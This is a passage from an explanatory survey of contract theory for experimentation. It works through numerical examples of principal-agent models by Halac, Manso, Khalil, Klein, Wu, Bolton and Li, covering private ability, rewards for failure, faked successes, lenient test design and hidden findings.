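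The principal can keep a less able agent out of the able agent's contract at no cost, by making that contract riskier if necessary. Raising its bonus by 1 and its fee by 0.45 leaves an able agent equally well off, but costs a less able one 0.12 on average because he succeeds less often. She cannot keep the able agent out of the less able agent's contract in this way. He can match the less able agent's chance of success at every date with half the effort by working in half of the periods, chosen at random.

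### What the able agent would do under the other contract

To work out how much rent to leave the able agent, the principal has to predict how he would behave under a contract meant for a less able one. This is easy in an ordinary sales problem, because the package a customer chooses fixes what he gets. It is harder with experimentation, because the contract sets only the payments and the deadline, and the agent decides how much to work.

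Under the nine-trial contract above, the able agent would stop after eight trials because the ninth would earn him 0.38 on average and cost him 0.40. The less able agent would still be willing to run the ninth. Under a 14-trial contract, the able agent would stop after ten. The cheapest bonuses for the principal depend on which trials the able agent plans to run, which in turn depends on the bonuses.

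Halac and colleagues can solve this problem for any discount factor if it is efficient for the able agent to work longer than the less able one. In that case, the able agent would run every trial in the less able agent's contract if he took it. If it is efficient for the able agent to stop sooner, as in the running example, they can find the best contracts only without discounting, where the number of trials he runs matters but their timing doesn't.

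With discounting, he may take breaks. In one of their examples, the able agent succeeds on a good project 95 per cent of the time and the less able one 75 per cent. The efficient number of trials is two for the able agent and three for the less able one. If the able agent took the less able one's three-trial contract, he would work twice. It would always be optimal for him to work in the first and third periods and rest in the second, but depending on how patient he is, he might do just as well by resting in the first period or the last.

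Halac and colleagues show that the principal never gains by making the less able agent work past his efficient stopping point, even though the able agent would abandon such a long contract early and so might be discouraged from choosing it. The principal can instead remove the last trial and adjust the payments so that the project is worth more and the able agent's rent is lower, whatever plan he would have followed under the longer contract.

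The result depends on learning. Suppose everyone knows that the project is good and work can continue until some fixed date. The less able agent then either works until that date or gets no contract. Every trial is equally valuable, and he is much more likely than the able agent to reach the later ones without a success, so the principal would lose more by cutting those trials than she would save in rent. When the parties learn from failure, the last efficient trials are worth almost nothing, so she loses little by cutting them.

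### Buying back a success at a rising price

In the example, the less able agent in effect buys the project for 1.05, and the principal buys back any success for 13.29.

With discounting, the buy-back price rises over time. Suppose the less able agent succeeds on 5 per cent of trials and the able one on 10 per cent, so it is efficient for the able agent to work longer, and the discount factor is 0.8. A four-trial contract for the less able agent then pays 16.86, 17.07, 17.24 and 17.33 for success on successive trials. These prices are just high enough to keep him working. If the principal raised them, the entry fee could recover the extra from him, but an able agent who took the contract would collect the higher prices more often, so his rent would rise.

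The able agent's bonuses are less tightly determined, because they only need to make him work and deter the less able agent from choosing his contract. Many different schedules do both.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Clarifications for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*, note that their descriptions of these contracts assume that the less able agent gets at least one trial. If the principal gives him none, the able agent has no other contract to choose and earns no rent. They also correct a statement about limited liability to say that a less able agent who works for only one period earns no rent. In the running example, a bonus of 8 would exactly compensate him for his effort on a single trial.

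### Why better agents can mean fewer successes

The less able agent gets fewer trials when able agents are more common, because the principal then has to pay the able agent's rent more often.

| Share of able agents | Trials for a less able agent | Able agent's rent | Good projects that succeed | Good projects that would succeed with efficient stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 2.53 | 76% | 78% |
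| 25% | 12 | 2.41 | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | 9 | 2.05 | 75% | 83% |
| 60% | 6 | 1.65 | 72% | 84% |
| 65% | 0 | 0.00 | 58% | 85% |

When the share of able agents rises from 50 to 65 per cent, the success rate falls from 75 to 58 per cent. The principal earns more by turning away less able agents whose work would have been worth its cost. Halac and colleagues therefore warn against using success rates to judge the quality of the agents or their projects. They suggest that this effect may help explain why farmers in poor countries adopt new technology less often than its benefits seem to justify.

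### Too few trials without hidden effort

Private information can also reduce experimentation when the principal sees everything the agent does. Gomes, Gottlieb and Maestri (2016), in *Experimentation and Project Selection*, study a firm that needs an investor's money to try a risky project and must set aside its safe business during the trial. The firm may have private information about how promising the project is and how much the safe business earns. A good project can succeed repeatedly, so the firm continues with it after a success.

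If the investor knows the safe income, the firm's private knowledge of the project causes no loss. She pays the firm the safe income it gives up, plus a tiny share of the project's net profit. The firm then has a reason to follow the efficient plan, and she keeps almost all the gains.

If only the firm knows its safe income, it can exaggerate it to get more compensation. Suppose the contract lasts three periods without discounting and each period of the project costs the investor 1. A good project earns 6 in half of all periods, and the safe income is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. If the project has a 60 per cent chance of being good, trying it is efficient if the safe income is at most 1.25. The investor funds only firms with a safe income of up to 1.125, half as many as would be efficient, because attracting a firm with a higher income would also mean paying more to all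 those with lower incomes. For the same reason, she tolerates fewer failures from some of the firms she funds.

In this example, the investor does no worse if the project's quality is private as well. She gives the firm half of all revenue and nothing else. If the firm stops after one failure, it expects to receive 1.8 over an average of 1.6 periods, or 1.125 per period, so only firms with a safe income below that accept.

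Gomes and colleagues find that a firm's private knowledge of its project's quality costs the investor nothing extra as long as the rent she must leave the firm does not rise faster and faster as the safe income increases. Otherwise she may have to offer the same contract to different kinds of firms. Some firms then earn less than they would if she knew how good their projects were.

In Halac and colleagues' model, an agent who hides only his ability cannot profit from doing so, because the principal knows what his effort costs and can reimburse him exactly. In Gomes and colleagues' model, the investor does not know how much income the firm loses by running a trial, and she cannot infer it from the project's results.

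### When production follows the trials

*Learning from Failures* (Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov, 2020) finds that a principal may want more tests than are efficient. In the model, the agent runs tests and then produces something whatever the results. A test succeeds when it reveals that production will be expensive. The principal can see the agent's effort but not his ability. She must cover his expected production cost, and he cannot quit after the tests.

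In one of their examples, a unit costs either 5 or 0.5 to produce, and the probability of the higher cost is 0.7. If the cost is high, an able agent discovers it in 35 per cent of tests and a less able one in 20 per cent. After tests in which neither discovers a high cost, both become more confident that the cost is low, but the able agent does so faster. So if he has pretended to be less able, the principal pays him for a higher production cost than he expects.

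| Tests without bad news | Cost per unit expected by an able agent | Cost per unit expected by a less able agent | Difference | Able agent's average gain per unit from pretending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 2.45 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last column takes into account that production on these terms happens only if none of the tests finds bad news. The able agent gains most from pretending to be less able if the less able agent's contract allows five tests. With more tests, both agents become almost certain that the cost is low, so pretending gains him less. If ten tests were efficient, allowing 15 would reduce the gain from 0.24 to 0.10 per unit. The principal would have to weigh this saving against the cost of the extra tests.

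The less able agent may also want to pretend to be able. He might collect the able agent's reward, but if the tests find nothing, he will be paid less for production than he expects it to cost. Making the able agent's test phase longer can increase this loss, so the principal may also ask the able agent to run too many tests.

The result reverses because production goes ahead after failure. In Halac and colleagues' model, a project without a success is worth nothing to either party, so the agent's private belief about it no longer matters. When he still has to produce something, his belief affects the cost he expects, and more tests can bring the two agents' expected costs closer together. Khalil and colleagues point out that the reversal requires only some output after failure, even if the amount is fixed in advance. They also find it when the tests look for good news.

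### Paying for failure

In the same model, the principal has a reason to reward failure. When both agents would otherwise lie, she pays the able agent his rent for success on the first test, where he has the greatest advantage. She pays the less able agent for whichever result an able agent posing as less able would be relatively less likely to produce.

Suppose that the cost is equally likely to be high or low, and that a test succeeds if it reveals a high cost. When the cost is high, each test succeeds with a probability of 40 per cent for the able agent and 20 per cent for the less able one. The able agent is then twice as likely as the less able one to have his first success on the first test, but only 0.84 times as likely to have it on the fourth and 0.63 times as likely on the fifth. He is about 0.8 times as likely to fail every test, whether the contract allows four or five. The principal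 rewards the less able agent for the outcome that is relatively least likely for the able agent, which is failure in a four-test contract and success on the last test in a five-test contract. Khalil and colleagues therefore expect more tolerance of failure in industries such as oil drilling, where each test is expensive and the test phase is short, than in online advertising.

In Bergemann and Hege's model, the investor should never reward failure, because the agent can fail by doing nothing. Khalil and colleagues (2026) combine hidden effort with private information and find that rewarding failure can still be worthwhile. Both agents are now equally good at testing, but one is more optimistic that production will be cheap, and a success proves him right.

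If the tests are inaccurate and take enough effort, hidden effort is the main problem. The principal then rewards only success, and both agents run too few tests. Production makes this worse, because an agent who secretly skips a test also gains later, when the principal overestimates his production cost.

If the tests are accurate and both agents would be tempted to lie, the principal instead pays the pessimistic agent for success on any test and a smaller amount if he fails them all. Suppose the optimistic agent sees a 50 per cent chance of a low cost, the pessimistic one sees 20 per cent, and each test detects a low cost nine times out of ten. A payment of 1 for failing two tests is worth 0.80 to the pessimistic agent but only 0.51 to an optimistic one who works. However, the principal must also raise the pessimistic agent's rewards for success so that he still has a reason to work.

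Accurate tests also quickly shrink the difference between the two agents' beliefs. In this example, it falls from 0.30 to 0.07 after one failure and to less than 0.01 after two. If tests are cheap enough, the principal therefore has the pessimistic agent run too many. She has the optimistic agent run too few, because a pessimistic agent who took his contract could skip tests and profit from her belief that he had run them and failed.

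The principal could instead hire one agent to run the tests and another to produce. An agent who skips tests then can't profit from production, so separate agents are cheaper when hidden effort is the main problem. When private information matters more, a single agent can be cheaper, because the principal already has to pay him a rent for telling the truth and can time that payment so that it also motivates him to work. Khalil and colleagues suggest that this tradeoff explains why drug companies hire outside firms to run clinical trials, while surgeons usually both diagnose and operate. Surgeons also have medical reasons to examine their own patients, so the practice is only weak evidence for the model.

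## Getting the agent to try the new method instead of the familiar one

An agent hired to try something new can often get results with a method he already knows. A chemist can vary a proven compound instead of testing an unproven one, and a manager can extend an old product line instead of starting another. The principal therefore has to discourage both idleness and the familiar method, but a payment that discourages one can make the other more attractive.

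### Two methods over two periods

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies an agent who works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period, the agent secretly chooses to idle, use the familiar method or try the new one. He has limited liability, and both he and the principal are risk-neutral and do not discount the future.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The new method either always works or never does, and both parties think there is a 75 per cent chance that it works. An idle agent still succeeds 40 per cent of the time, because part of the existing business runs without the agent's work. A period of work takes 0.4 units of effort with the familiar method and 0.8 with the new one.

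The sensible way to experiment is to try the new method first, keep it if it works and otherwise go back to the familiar one. This produces 1.70 successes on average, compared with 1.60 from using the familiar method twice. But it takes 0.70 more effort, so it is efficient only if a success is worth more than 7.

A bonus of 1 for each success is just enough to keep the agent from idling, but he will use the familiar method because it earns him 0.80 after effort, while the new method would earn him 0.20. If the principal pays the same bonus for every success, she has to raise it to 7 before he will experiment, at an average cost of 11.90.

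She can do it for much less if his pay depends on the order of the results. After a first failure, she needs a bonus of 1 for success in the second period, so that he returns to the familiar method instead of idling. Let *w*(SS) be his total pay for two successes and *w*(F) an immediate payment for a first failure. He has 27 possible plans, because he chooses among three actions at the start, after a success and after a failure. Only two of the alternatives matter here. He must not prefer to use the familiar method throughout:

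0.11 *w*(SS) + 0.05 *w*(F) ≥ 0.66.

He must also not prefer to idle first and use the familiar method afterwards:

0.43 *w*(SS) − 0.35 *w*(F) ≥ 1.38.

The coefficients are differences in probability. An agent who experiments succeeds twice with probability 0.75, compared with 0.64 if he uses the familiar method and 0.32 if he idles first. He fails in the first period with probability 0.25, compared with 0.20 if he uses the familiar method and 0.60 if he idles. The right-hand sides are the extra effort of experimenting, adjusted for the bonus he can earn after failing in the first period.

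The cheapest solution is *w*(SS) = 5 and *w*(F) = 2.2. The table compares it with the contract for the familiar method and with the best contract when the new method takes no more effort than the familiar one.

| Results | Familiar method | New method, twice the effort | New method, same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 2.00 | 5.00 | 1.58 |
| Success, then failure | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
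| Failure, then success | 1.00 | 3.20 | 1.00 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Average pay | 1.60 | 4.50 | 1.39 |

Under both contracts for the new method, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. In this example, a new method that has worked once never fails, so a success followed by a failure proves that the agent did something else. Manso shows that the principal pays nothing for a success followed by a failure even when the evidence is less clear. Rewarding the first success would favour the familiar method, which succeeds more often at the start. By waiting, the principal also learns more about what the agent did.

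When the new method takes twice the effort, getting the agent to try it raises his average pay from 1.60 to 4.50. The principal gains only 0.10 successes, so she wants the experiment only if a success is worth more than 29. If a success is worth 20, she keeps the familiar method even though the new one is efficient. This is another source of under-experimentation, and it occurs even when the agent never idles.

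### When failure earns a reward

In this example, the principal pays for a first failure because it suggests that the agent tried the new method. A first failure is 1.25 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes are only 1.17 times as likely. Manso calls exploration radical when failure is stronger evidence of the new method than two successes are. Without the payment for failure, *w*(SS) would have to be 6 and the average pay would rise to 4.70.

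However, failure is even better evidence that the agent idled. If the payment were above 2.2, the agent would rather idle in the first period unless the principal also raised the reward for two successes.

If the new method takes no more effort than the familiar one, the familiar method no longer tempts the agent, and the principal no longer needs to pay him for failure. Paying him 1 for failure would only make idleness more attractive. To offset this, the principal would have to raise *w*(SS) by 0.81, and the agent's average pay would rise by 0.86.

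Manso's conditions imply that when both methods take the same effort and the new one is worth trying, the best contract never includes an outright reward for failure. When the new method takes more effort, the contract can include that reward only if the familiar method succeeds at least half the time, since otherwise failure is too weak a sign of which method the agent used. In Manso's numerical example, the agent receives 0.67 for failing when both methods take equal effort. But the principal would not want the experiment in that case, because it produces 0.86 successes on average and the familiar method produces 1.00.

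The principal can also avoid paying for failure itself by raising the agent's bonus for a later success from 1 to 3.75, instead of giving him 2.2 after a first failure. He expects to collect the bonus 80 per cent of the time, so the increase of 2.75 is worth 2.2 to him and his incentives don't change. Manso notes that the extra amount can be paid in either period.

### Commitment, job security and feedback

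Suppose the principal can promise pay for only one period at a time. In the second period, she will offer just enough to make the agent work, and he can collect that pay whichever method produced his first result. His first choice therefore depends only on what the first result is worth to him. If success is worth more than failure, the familiar method gives him a better chance of it for less effort. If failure is worth more, idling is the surest way to fail. So no one-period bonus gets him to try the new method, although keeping him on the familiar one requires no long-term promise.

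Firing the agent after a first failure discourages idling, because he loses his later earnings if he idles and fails, but it also makes the new method riskier for him. When the new method takes twice the effort, firing him saves the principal an average of 0.20 in second-period pay. However, she then has to raise the payment for failure from 2.2 to 2.6, which reduces the saving to 0.10. She should therefore sometimes keep an agent whose further work is worth less than his pay.

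When both methods take the same effort, the principal only has to keep the agent from idling, and the threat of dismissal does this well. In that case, firing him after a failure saves 0.44, more than twice the pay she avoids. She may even fire an agent whose further work would be worth more than it costs.

Manso uses the first case to defend some unpopular features of executive pay. Share options that vest late reward lasting success, and a severance payment can reward failure. A board that is slow to dismiss a manager gives him security, as tenure does for a researcher. The argument holds only if the manager is choosing between old and new strategies. If he is mainly tempted to idle, the same protections make him more expensive to motivate.

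The agent needs feedback to know when to change methods. Suppose only the principal sees the first result and doesn't share it. An agent who starts with the new method and stays with it produces 1.50 successes on average, fewer than the 1.60 from the familiar method. The experiment is worthwhile only if he hears about a failure in time to switch back. Manso finds that a principal who wants the agent to use the familiar method does better to withhold the result, because the agent has nothing to adjust and, uninformed, has fewer ways to exploit the contract.

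### When the agent can fake a success

A scientist hired to test a hypothesis may be able to produce a publishable result without testing it, by using old knowledge or manipulating data. *The Importance of Being Honest* (Klein, 2011) studies a principal who cares only about the first genuine success. She sees when successes occur but cannot tell genuine ones from fakes until it is too late to adjust the agent's pay. At any moment, the agent can investigate honestly, use a shortcut that produces fake successes at a known rate, or idle.

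Suppose honest work yields an average of two successes a year if the hypothesis is true and none if it is false, while the shortcut yields an average of one. If the agent's belief that the hypothesis is true has fallen to 0.3, he expects honest work to produce 0.6 successes a year, fewer than the shortcut. A bonus for the first success, however large, would therefore lead him to use the shortcut.

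The principal can instead pay only for later successes. An agent who has had a genuine success knows that the hypothesis is true, so he is confident of producing more. A cheat still believes it is true with probability 0.3. Suppose the agent receives a prize only if he achieves two further successes within a tenth of a year of the first. The agent with a genuine success has a 1.75 per cent chance of doing so. A cheat does best by starting to work honestly, which gives him 0.3 times that chance, or 0.53 per cent, compared with 0.47 per cent if he keeps using the shortcut.

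If the prize is large enough to make this opportunity worth 1 to an honest agent, it is worth about 0.3 to a cheat. At a belief of 0.3, honest work earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 a year, and the shortcut earns 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Honest work still pays twice as much as the shortcut until the belief falls to about 0.27, because a lower belief reduces the chance of a genuine success and the value of a fake one in the same proportion. Below 0.27, a cheat does better to keep using the shortcut, so the value of a fake success stops falling. The principal can deal with more pessimistic agents by requiring more successes. Requiring three further successes instead of two lowers this limit to about 0.13.

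Klein proves that the principal can make cheating worse for the agent than idling in this way whenever honest work on a true hypothesis succeeds faster than the shortcut. She then has to pay the agent only enough to prevent idling, as she would if no shortcut existed. The further successes are worth nothing to her, but the prospect of them deters the agent from cheating to get the first one.

If the shortcut produces successes at least as fast as honest work, no contract can get the agent to work honestly. He can use the shortcut just enough to match the pattern of successes from honest work, then idle for the rest of his time and receive the same pay.

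Klein attributes the extra cost in Manso's model to its limited evidence, since two periods with two outcomes each give the principal limited information about the agent's method. A long enough series of successes can distinguish the methods as reliably as the principal likes. But such a series is rare, so the prize for it must be very large. In the example the prize is 57 times the value of the opportunity, and it would be about 5,000 times that value if the agent had only a hundredth of a year. Klein shortens this final phase so that an agent who cheats can't profit by idling in it. An agent who dislikes risk would value such a prize at far less than its average payout, so the scheme depends heavily on the agent being indifferent to risk. The scheme also doesn't remove the agent's usual temptation to postpone success, so the principal still ends the project too early.

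### Going deeper or trying something else

The agent may face many possible approaches instead of one new method. In Wu's model, the agent can keep working on the approaches he has or open another at a private cost. Some approaches can never work, and the problem may be easy or hard. A failure may therefore mean that the approach can never work or that it needs more time.

This ambiguity leads even an agent who works for himself to return to abandoned ideas. In one example, he spends 1.06 units of time on his first approach and the same on a second. He then divides his effort between the two until time 2.25, when he starts a third. Failure on the second approach makes him think the problem is hard, so the first approach's failure counts less against it. If he knew the difficulty from the start, he would never go back.

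An entrepreneur who bears the cost of new approaches but receives only part of the prize opens too few. Suppose success is worth 1, and a batch of new approaches costs him 0.5 and contains 0.85 workable ones on average. With the other numbers from one of Wu's examples, he would put 2.2 units of work into each batch if he kept the whole prize, and 2.8 if he received a fixed 80 per cent of it. With a share of 59 per cent or less, he would open no batches.

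An investor who can commit to reducing the agent's share over time gives him another reason to hurry. In Wu's analysis, the agent's incentive at any moment equals his current share plus the ratio of its rate of decline to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a share of 70 per cent that is falling by one percentage point a year motivates him as much as a fixed share of 80 per cent.

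If both parties know how hard the problem is, the best share falls steadily, towards 59 per cent in this example. The entrepreneur starts more approaches early and fewer later. An investor who cannot commit offers a constant share.

Learning about the problem's difficulty has the opposite effect. As failures accumulate, both parties come to suspect that the problem is hard, and the entrepreneur becomes less willing to pay for new approaches. The investor doesn't bear that cost, so she may raise his share to keep him searching. Wu isolates this effect in a model with a single approach that both parties know can work, where the agent chooses only how hard to work on it. In that model, the agent's share never falls while he is working.

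Together, the two forces can make the share fall, rise and then fall again. This happens in an example where the problem is 95 per cent likely to be easy, and success comes only one-sixtieth as fast if it is hard. The share rises in the middle period as doubts grow. These results cover only contracts under which the entrepreneur keeps opening new approaches while deepening old ones. They leave out deadlines, which might serve the investor better.

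### Why rewards for hard work discourage bold science

Limited liability is the main obstacle in Manso's model. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, consider scientists who dislike risking their livelihoods. Each scientist secretly chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. The scientific community sees only what he publishes and rewards him with jobs, money and prestige.

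In their example, a project's risk is its chance of failure under full effort, and a riskier project is more valuable if it succeeds. With full effort, a cautious project with a risk of 0.3 fails 30 per cent of the time and a bold one with a risk of 0.5 fails 50 per cent of the time. But a scientist who puts only half the effort into the cautious project fails 65 per cent of the time. A failure therefore makes it more likely that he chose a bold project, which is desirable, but also that he put in too little effort.

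If the community could observe effort, it could pay everyone who worked hard the same amount, whatever they published. Scientists would then have no reason to avoid risk, even if nobody could see which risks they took. Because effort is hidden, the community has to pay more for publication than for failure, and this draws scientists towards safer projects. It could restore bold research by paying much more for major discoveries, but scientists' incomes would then depend more on luck.

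Gross and Bergstrom assume that scientists effectively set their own reward system and prefer a more even one. In the example, the most productive choice is full effort and a risk of 0.5, which gives an average scientific value of 0.25. Under the system scientists prefer, the average is about 0.203, or 19 per cent less. A planner who cared only about discoveries could get the full 0.25, but the scientists would be worse off.

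Gross and Bergstrom prove that, under some technical conditions, this system always leads to too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. For effort that also improves a publication's quality, they rely on a numerical example. Their model rules out paying more for a failure than for a publication, so it cannot show whether Manso's reward for failure would help. It also gives each scientist a single project. They point out that real scientists can combine risky projects with safe ones, which may protect their careers when a risky project fails.

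### Tests designed to pass

Even an agent who works hard on the right project may test it in an uninformative way. *Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies an entrepreneur who runs an early test of a technology for an investor. The investor sees whether the technology passes but doesn't understand the test well enough to judge how strict it was. The entrepreneur enjoys working on the venture and wants it to continue.

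Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being workable. Full development costs 30 and a workable technology is worth 100, so developing it without a test would lose money on average. A test costs 2. Strict and lenient tests both pass 90 per cent of workable technologies, but the strict test passes only 10 per cent of unworkable ones, while the lenient test passes 50 per cent. The investor can expect to earn 8.2 with the strict test and lose 1.4 with the lenient one.

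The entrepreneur prefers the lenient test because it gives him a 58 per cent chance of continuing, compared with 26 per cent under the strict test. Offering him shares doesn't change this, because shares pay only if a workable technology passes, which is equally likely under both tests, and he loses none of his own money if an unworkable one goes ahead. The investor foresees his choice and refuses to fund even the test.

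Paying the entrepreneur when the technology fails the test can solve the problem, but the amount has to be right. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to him. With a payment below 1, he still chooses the lenient test. At exactly 1, he doesn't mind whether the technology passes, so he is willing to use the strict test, and the investor expects to earn 7.46. Above 1, he wants the technology to fail. If he can design a test that rejects half of all workable technologies as well as 90 per cent of unworkable ones, a payment of 2 reduces the investor's expected profit to 0.96.

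Shares can help in other cases. If a better instrument makes a test more accurate in both directions, an entrepreneur with a large enough stake may choose it so that he doesn't miss a workable technology. Bolton and colleagues also suggest that a university, which has the expertise and a reputation to protect, could check the test's design.

The model excludes idleness and diversion of funds by design. If the entrepreneur could produce a failed test without working, a payment for failure would also reward idleness.

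### Where tolerance pays for idleness

Advice to tolerate failure can mean letting an agent who has failed keep his job and earn a later reward, or it can mean paying him for the failure itself. Manso's contract for two equally demanding methods lets the agent continue but doesn't pay him for failing. Suppose a principal in that situation mistakenly adds a payment of 2.2 for a first failure, which would suit a new method that takes twice the effort, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The agent then does better by idling in the first period, which earns him 1.91 net of effort, than by trying the new method, which earns him 1.14.

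Manso's reason for paying agents for failure applies only when there is a familiar method, and Bergemann and Hege's model has none. Khalil and colleagues found a separate reason that applies to agents with private information.

The case for rewarding failure is also weaker if the principal can see which method the agent chose. Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú (2023), in *Optimal Incentives for Corporate Innovation*, consider a manager who secretly decides whether to investigate a new product and then openly decides whether to launch it. The owner wants him to launch only if his research is encouraging.

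Suppose the new product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, while the existing product succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The manager can find out which kind the new product is with 90 per cent accuracy, at an effort cost of 0.4. The best contract pays him 2.50 for a successful launch, nothing for a failed launch, and a fixed 1.25 if he keeps the existing product.

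This contract protects the manager when he decides not to innovate and exposes him to risk when he does. Without research, he expects 1.25 whether he launches blindly or keeps the old product. With research, he also expects 1.25 after subtracting the cost of his effort, so he is just willing to do it. A reward for failed launches would make launching blindly more attractive. Celentani and colleagues therefore recommend nearly the opposite of what Manso does, mainly because the owner no longer has to infer from a failure that the manager tried something new.

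Principals often have only imperfect evidence about what the agent did. Manso argues that they should base the agent's pay partly on that evidence and partly on results, with more weight on the evidence as it becomes more reliable. Bank of America, for example, used 25 branches to test new services and gave the responsible team a target failure rate of 30 per cent. In the first year only 10 per cent of the team's experiments failed, and its leader explained that the team would lose acceptance within the bank if too many did. Executives considered raising the target to 40 per cent. Such a target can encourage bolder experiments if the bank can check what the team tried, but without that check the team could meet it by running careless ones.

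## When the agent sees promising signs that the principal cannot see

A scientist may notice a promising reading under the microscope long before his drug passes a trial, and the company that employs him may be unable to interpret it. Li asks whether the principal should tie the agent's pay to his reports of such findings.

In this model, the principal sees any success, but only the agent sees a finding. A finding can occur only on a good project, so it proves to the agent that the project is good, but it has no value in itself and doesn't end the project. The agent can hide a finding or falsely claim one. He supplies effort, handles no money and has limited liability. The principal can commit to a contract.

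Suppose that each trial of a good project in the running example also produces a finding with probability 0.2, whether or not the trial succeeds. A trial that produces neither a success nor a finding now multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.64 instead of 0.8, so a planner would give up after seven such trials instead of ten. A finding proves that the project is good. The planner would then continue until it succeeded, because a trial of a good project costs 0.4 and earns 4 on average. The findings raise the project's value from 6.03 to 7.20.

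### Why the agent would hide a finding

If both parties see the finding, the principal can then lower the bonus. The agent now knows the project is good, so a bonus of 0.4/0.2 = 2 is enough to keep him working.

Before a finding, the bonus has to be much higher. As in the contracts without findings, it is constant when there is no discounting, and the last trial determines its size. The principal should allow four trials without a finding. The belief before the fourth trial is 0.208, so the bonus is 9.63. The surplus is 6.69 and the agent's rent is 0.96, which leaves the principal 5.73. A fifth trial would add 0.34 to the surplus but 0.99 to the rent.

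This contract fails if only the agent sees the finding. Suppose he makes a finding on the first trial. If he reports it, his bonus drops to 2, which just covers his effort. If he keeps quiet, he can work for a bonus of 9.63 on each of the next three trials, which is worth 3.72 to him after effort. He has no reason to fake a finding, because that would only get him the low bonus, and an agent who isn't sure that the project is good won't work for that.

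To get an honest report, the principal must therefore give the agent at least what he would earn by staying silent. She could, for instance, pay him for the report or give him higher bonuses after it.

### One sequence of bonuses, with or without a report

Li proves that the principal can do as well as possible without using reports. The principal announces one sequence of bonuses in advance, and the bonus for a success depends only on when it happens. The table shows this contract for the running example.

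| Trial | Bonus without a finding, if findings are public | Posted bonus, if findings are private | Value to the agent of a finding on this trial, under the posted bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.63 | 7.13 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 9.63 | 7.63 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 8.41 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 9.63 | 9.63 | 0.00 |
| 5 and later | – | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Li calls the first four trials the research stage and the rest the development stage. After four trials without a finding, the agent stops, because a bonus of 2 no longer covers his effort. An agent who has had a finding carries on until he succeeds. The principal can therefore tell whether the agent has had a finding by whether he keeps working after the fourth trial.

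The bonuses rise during the research stage because a finding is worth less to the agent the later it comes. After a finding on the first trial, he can work for three more high bonuses, knowing that the project is good. That prospect gives him a reason to work on the first trial, so the principal can offer a smaller bonus for success. A finding on the fourth trial leads to no more high bonuses, so the bonus for success has to provide the whole incentive. On a good project, the chance of success times the bonus, plus the chance of a finding without a success times the finding's value, equals 1.93 on every trial. The agent's growing pessimism doesn't explain the rise, because when findings are public and there is no discounting, the bonus stays constant even as he grows more pessimistic.

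The principal gains nothing from reports because the agent can hide what he knows. She would like to pay him less after a finding, but she can't pay him less than he would earn by staying silent. The posted bonuses already pay him exactly that amount, because they don't depend on whether he reports. The same sequence of bonuses works for every agent with a finding, because each is certain that the project is good, no matter when he found out.

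She also has no reason to pay more than this after a finding. In Li's main model, even a bad project occasionally succeeds. An agent who has secretly skipped a trial is more optimistic than an honest one, so he expects more findings per success. Paying for findings would make skipping trials more attractive, so the principal prefers to pay for success. She lowers what a finding is worth to the agent until he is just willing to report it.

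### What secrecy costs

In one of Li's examples, a trial costs 1 and success is worth 8. The project is good with probability 0.75. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.5 if the project is good and 0.1 if it is bad. A trial of a good project produces a finding with probability 0.1. If findings are public, the principal pays 3.68 for a success on any of the first three trials, and the agent's rent is 0.616. If she kept these bonuses for everyone when findings are private, the rent would rise to 0.677. She reduces it to 0.618 by instead paying 3.57 for a success on the first trial, 3.61 on the second and 3.68 on the third. Secrecy therefore costs her only 0.002 out of a profit of 3.34.

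In the running example, the principal loses nothing by not seeing the agent's findings, and she still keeps 5.73. Bad projects never succeed in this example, so successes and findings both occur only on good projects. A shirker and an honest agent then expect the same number of findings per success, so it doesn't matter to the principal whether she rewards successes or findings.

Contracts that use reports can do equally well, but if reporting costs even a little, the posted bonuses are better. The principal also gains nothing if the agent can prove his finding, for example with a laboratory record. Proof prevents him from faking a finding but not from hiding one, and the same contract remains optimal.

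Li compares the contract with grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a project, but it generally sets the amount for each year when it makes the award. The parallel is loose, since these grants pay for research costs instead of rewarding success, and a fixed budget is also easier to administer.

### When more information leaves both sides worse off

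In the running example, both parties gain from the possibility of findings. Without it, the principal would earn 4.41 and the agent 0.64.

Li shows that more frequent findings can also hurt both the principal and the agent. Suppose a trial costs 1, success is worth 5.5, and the project is good with probability 0.9. A trial succeeds 40 per cent of the time on a good project and 15 per cent on a bad one. If the chance of a finding on a good project rises from 35 to 40 per cent, the most a planner could achieve rises slightly, from 2.618 to 2.622. But the principal shortens the research stage from three trials to two. Her profit falls from 2.245 to 2.240, and the agent's rent falls from 0.250 to 0.077.

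When findings are more frequent, a trial without one is stronger evidence that the project is bad. This increases the learning rent, so the principal has to pay more to keep the agent working for three trials. This can also happen when findings are public.

Secrecy can hurt the agent as well as the principal. If the number of research trials is fixed, the agent gains whatever the principal loses. But the principal may respond to secrecy by allowing fewer trials. In another of Li's examples, she cuts the research stage from six trials to five, and the agent's rent falls from 0.347 to 0.208.

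### Hidden successes, doubtful findings and bad news

In the example with bonuses of 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68, an agent who could also hide a success would wait until the third trial to announce it. Li finds that, without discounting and for a given length of research stage, the principal can then either pay the last research bonus throughout the research stage and the low bonus afterwards, or pay a single bonus for ever. In this example the single bonus is cheaper. At 3.56 it keeps an agent without a finding working for three trials, and his rent rises only from 0.618 to 0.628.

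If findings can arrive whether or not the agent works, the prospect of a finding discourages effort, because an early success would end the project before he could profit from one. Without discounting, the principal then does best to pay for no work until a finding arrives.

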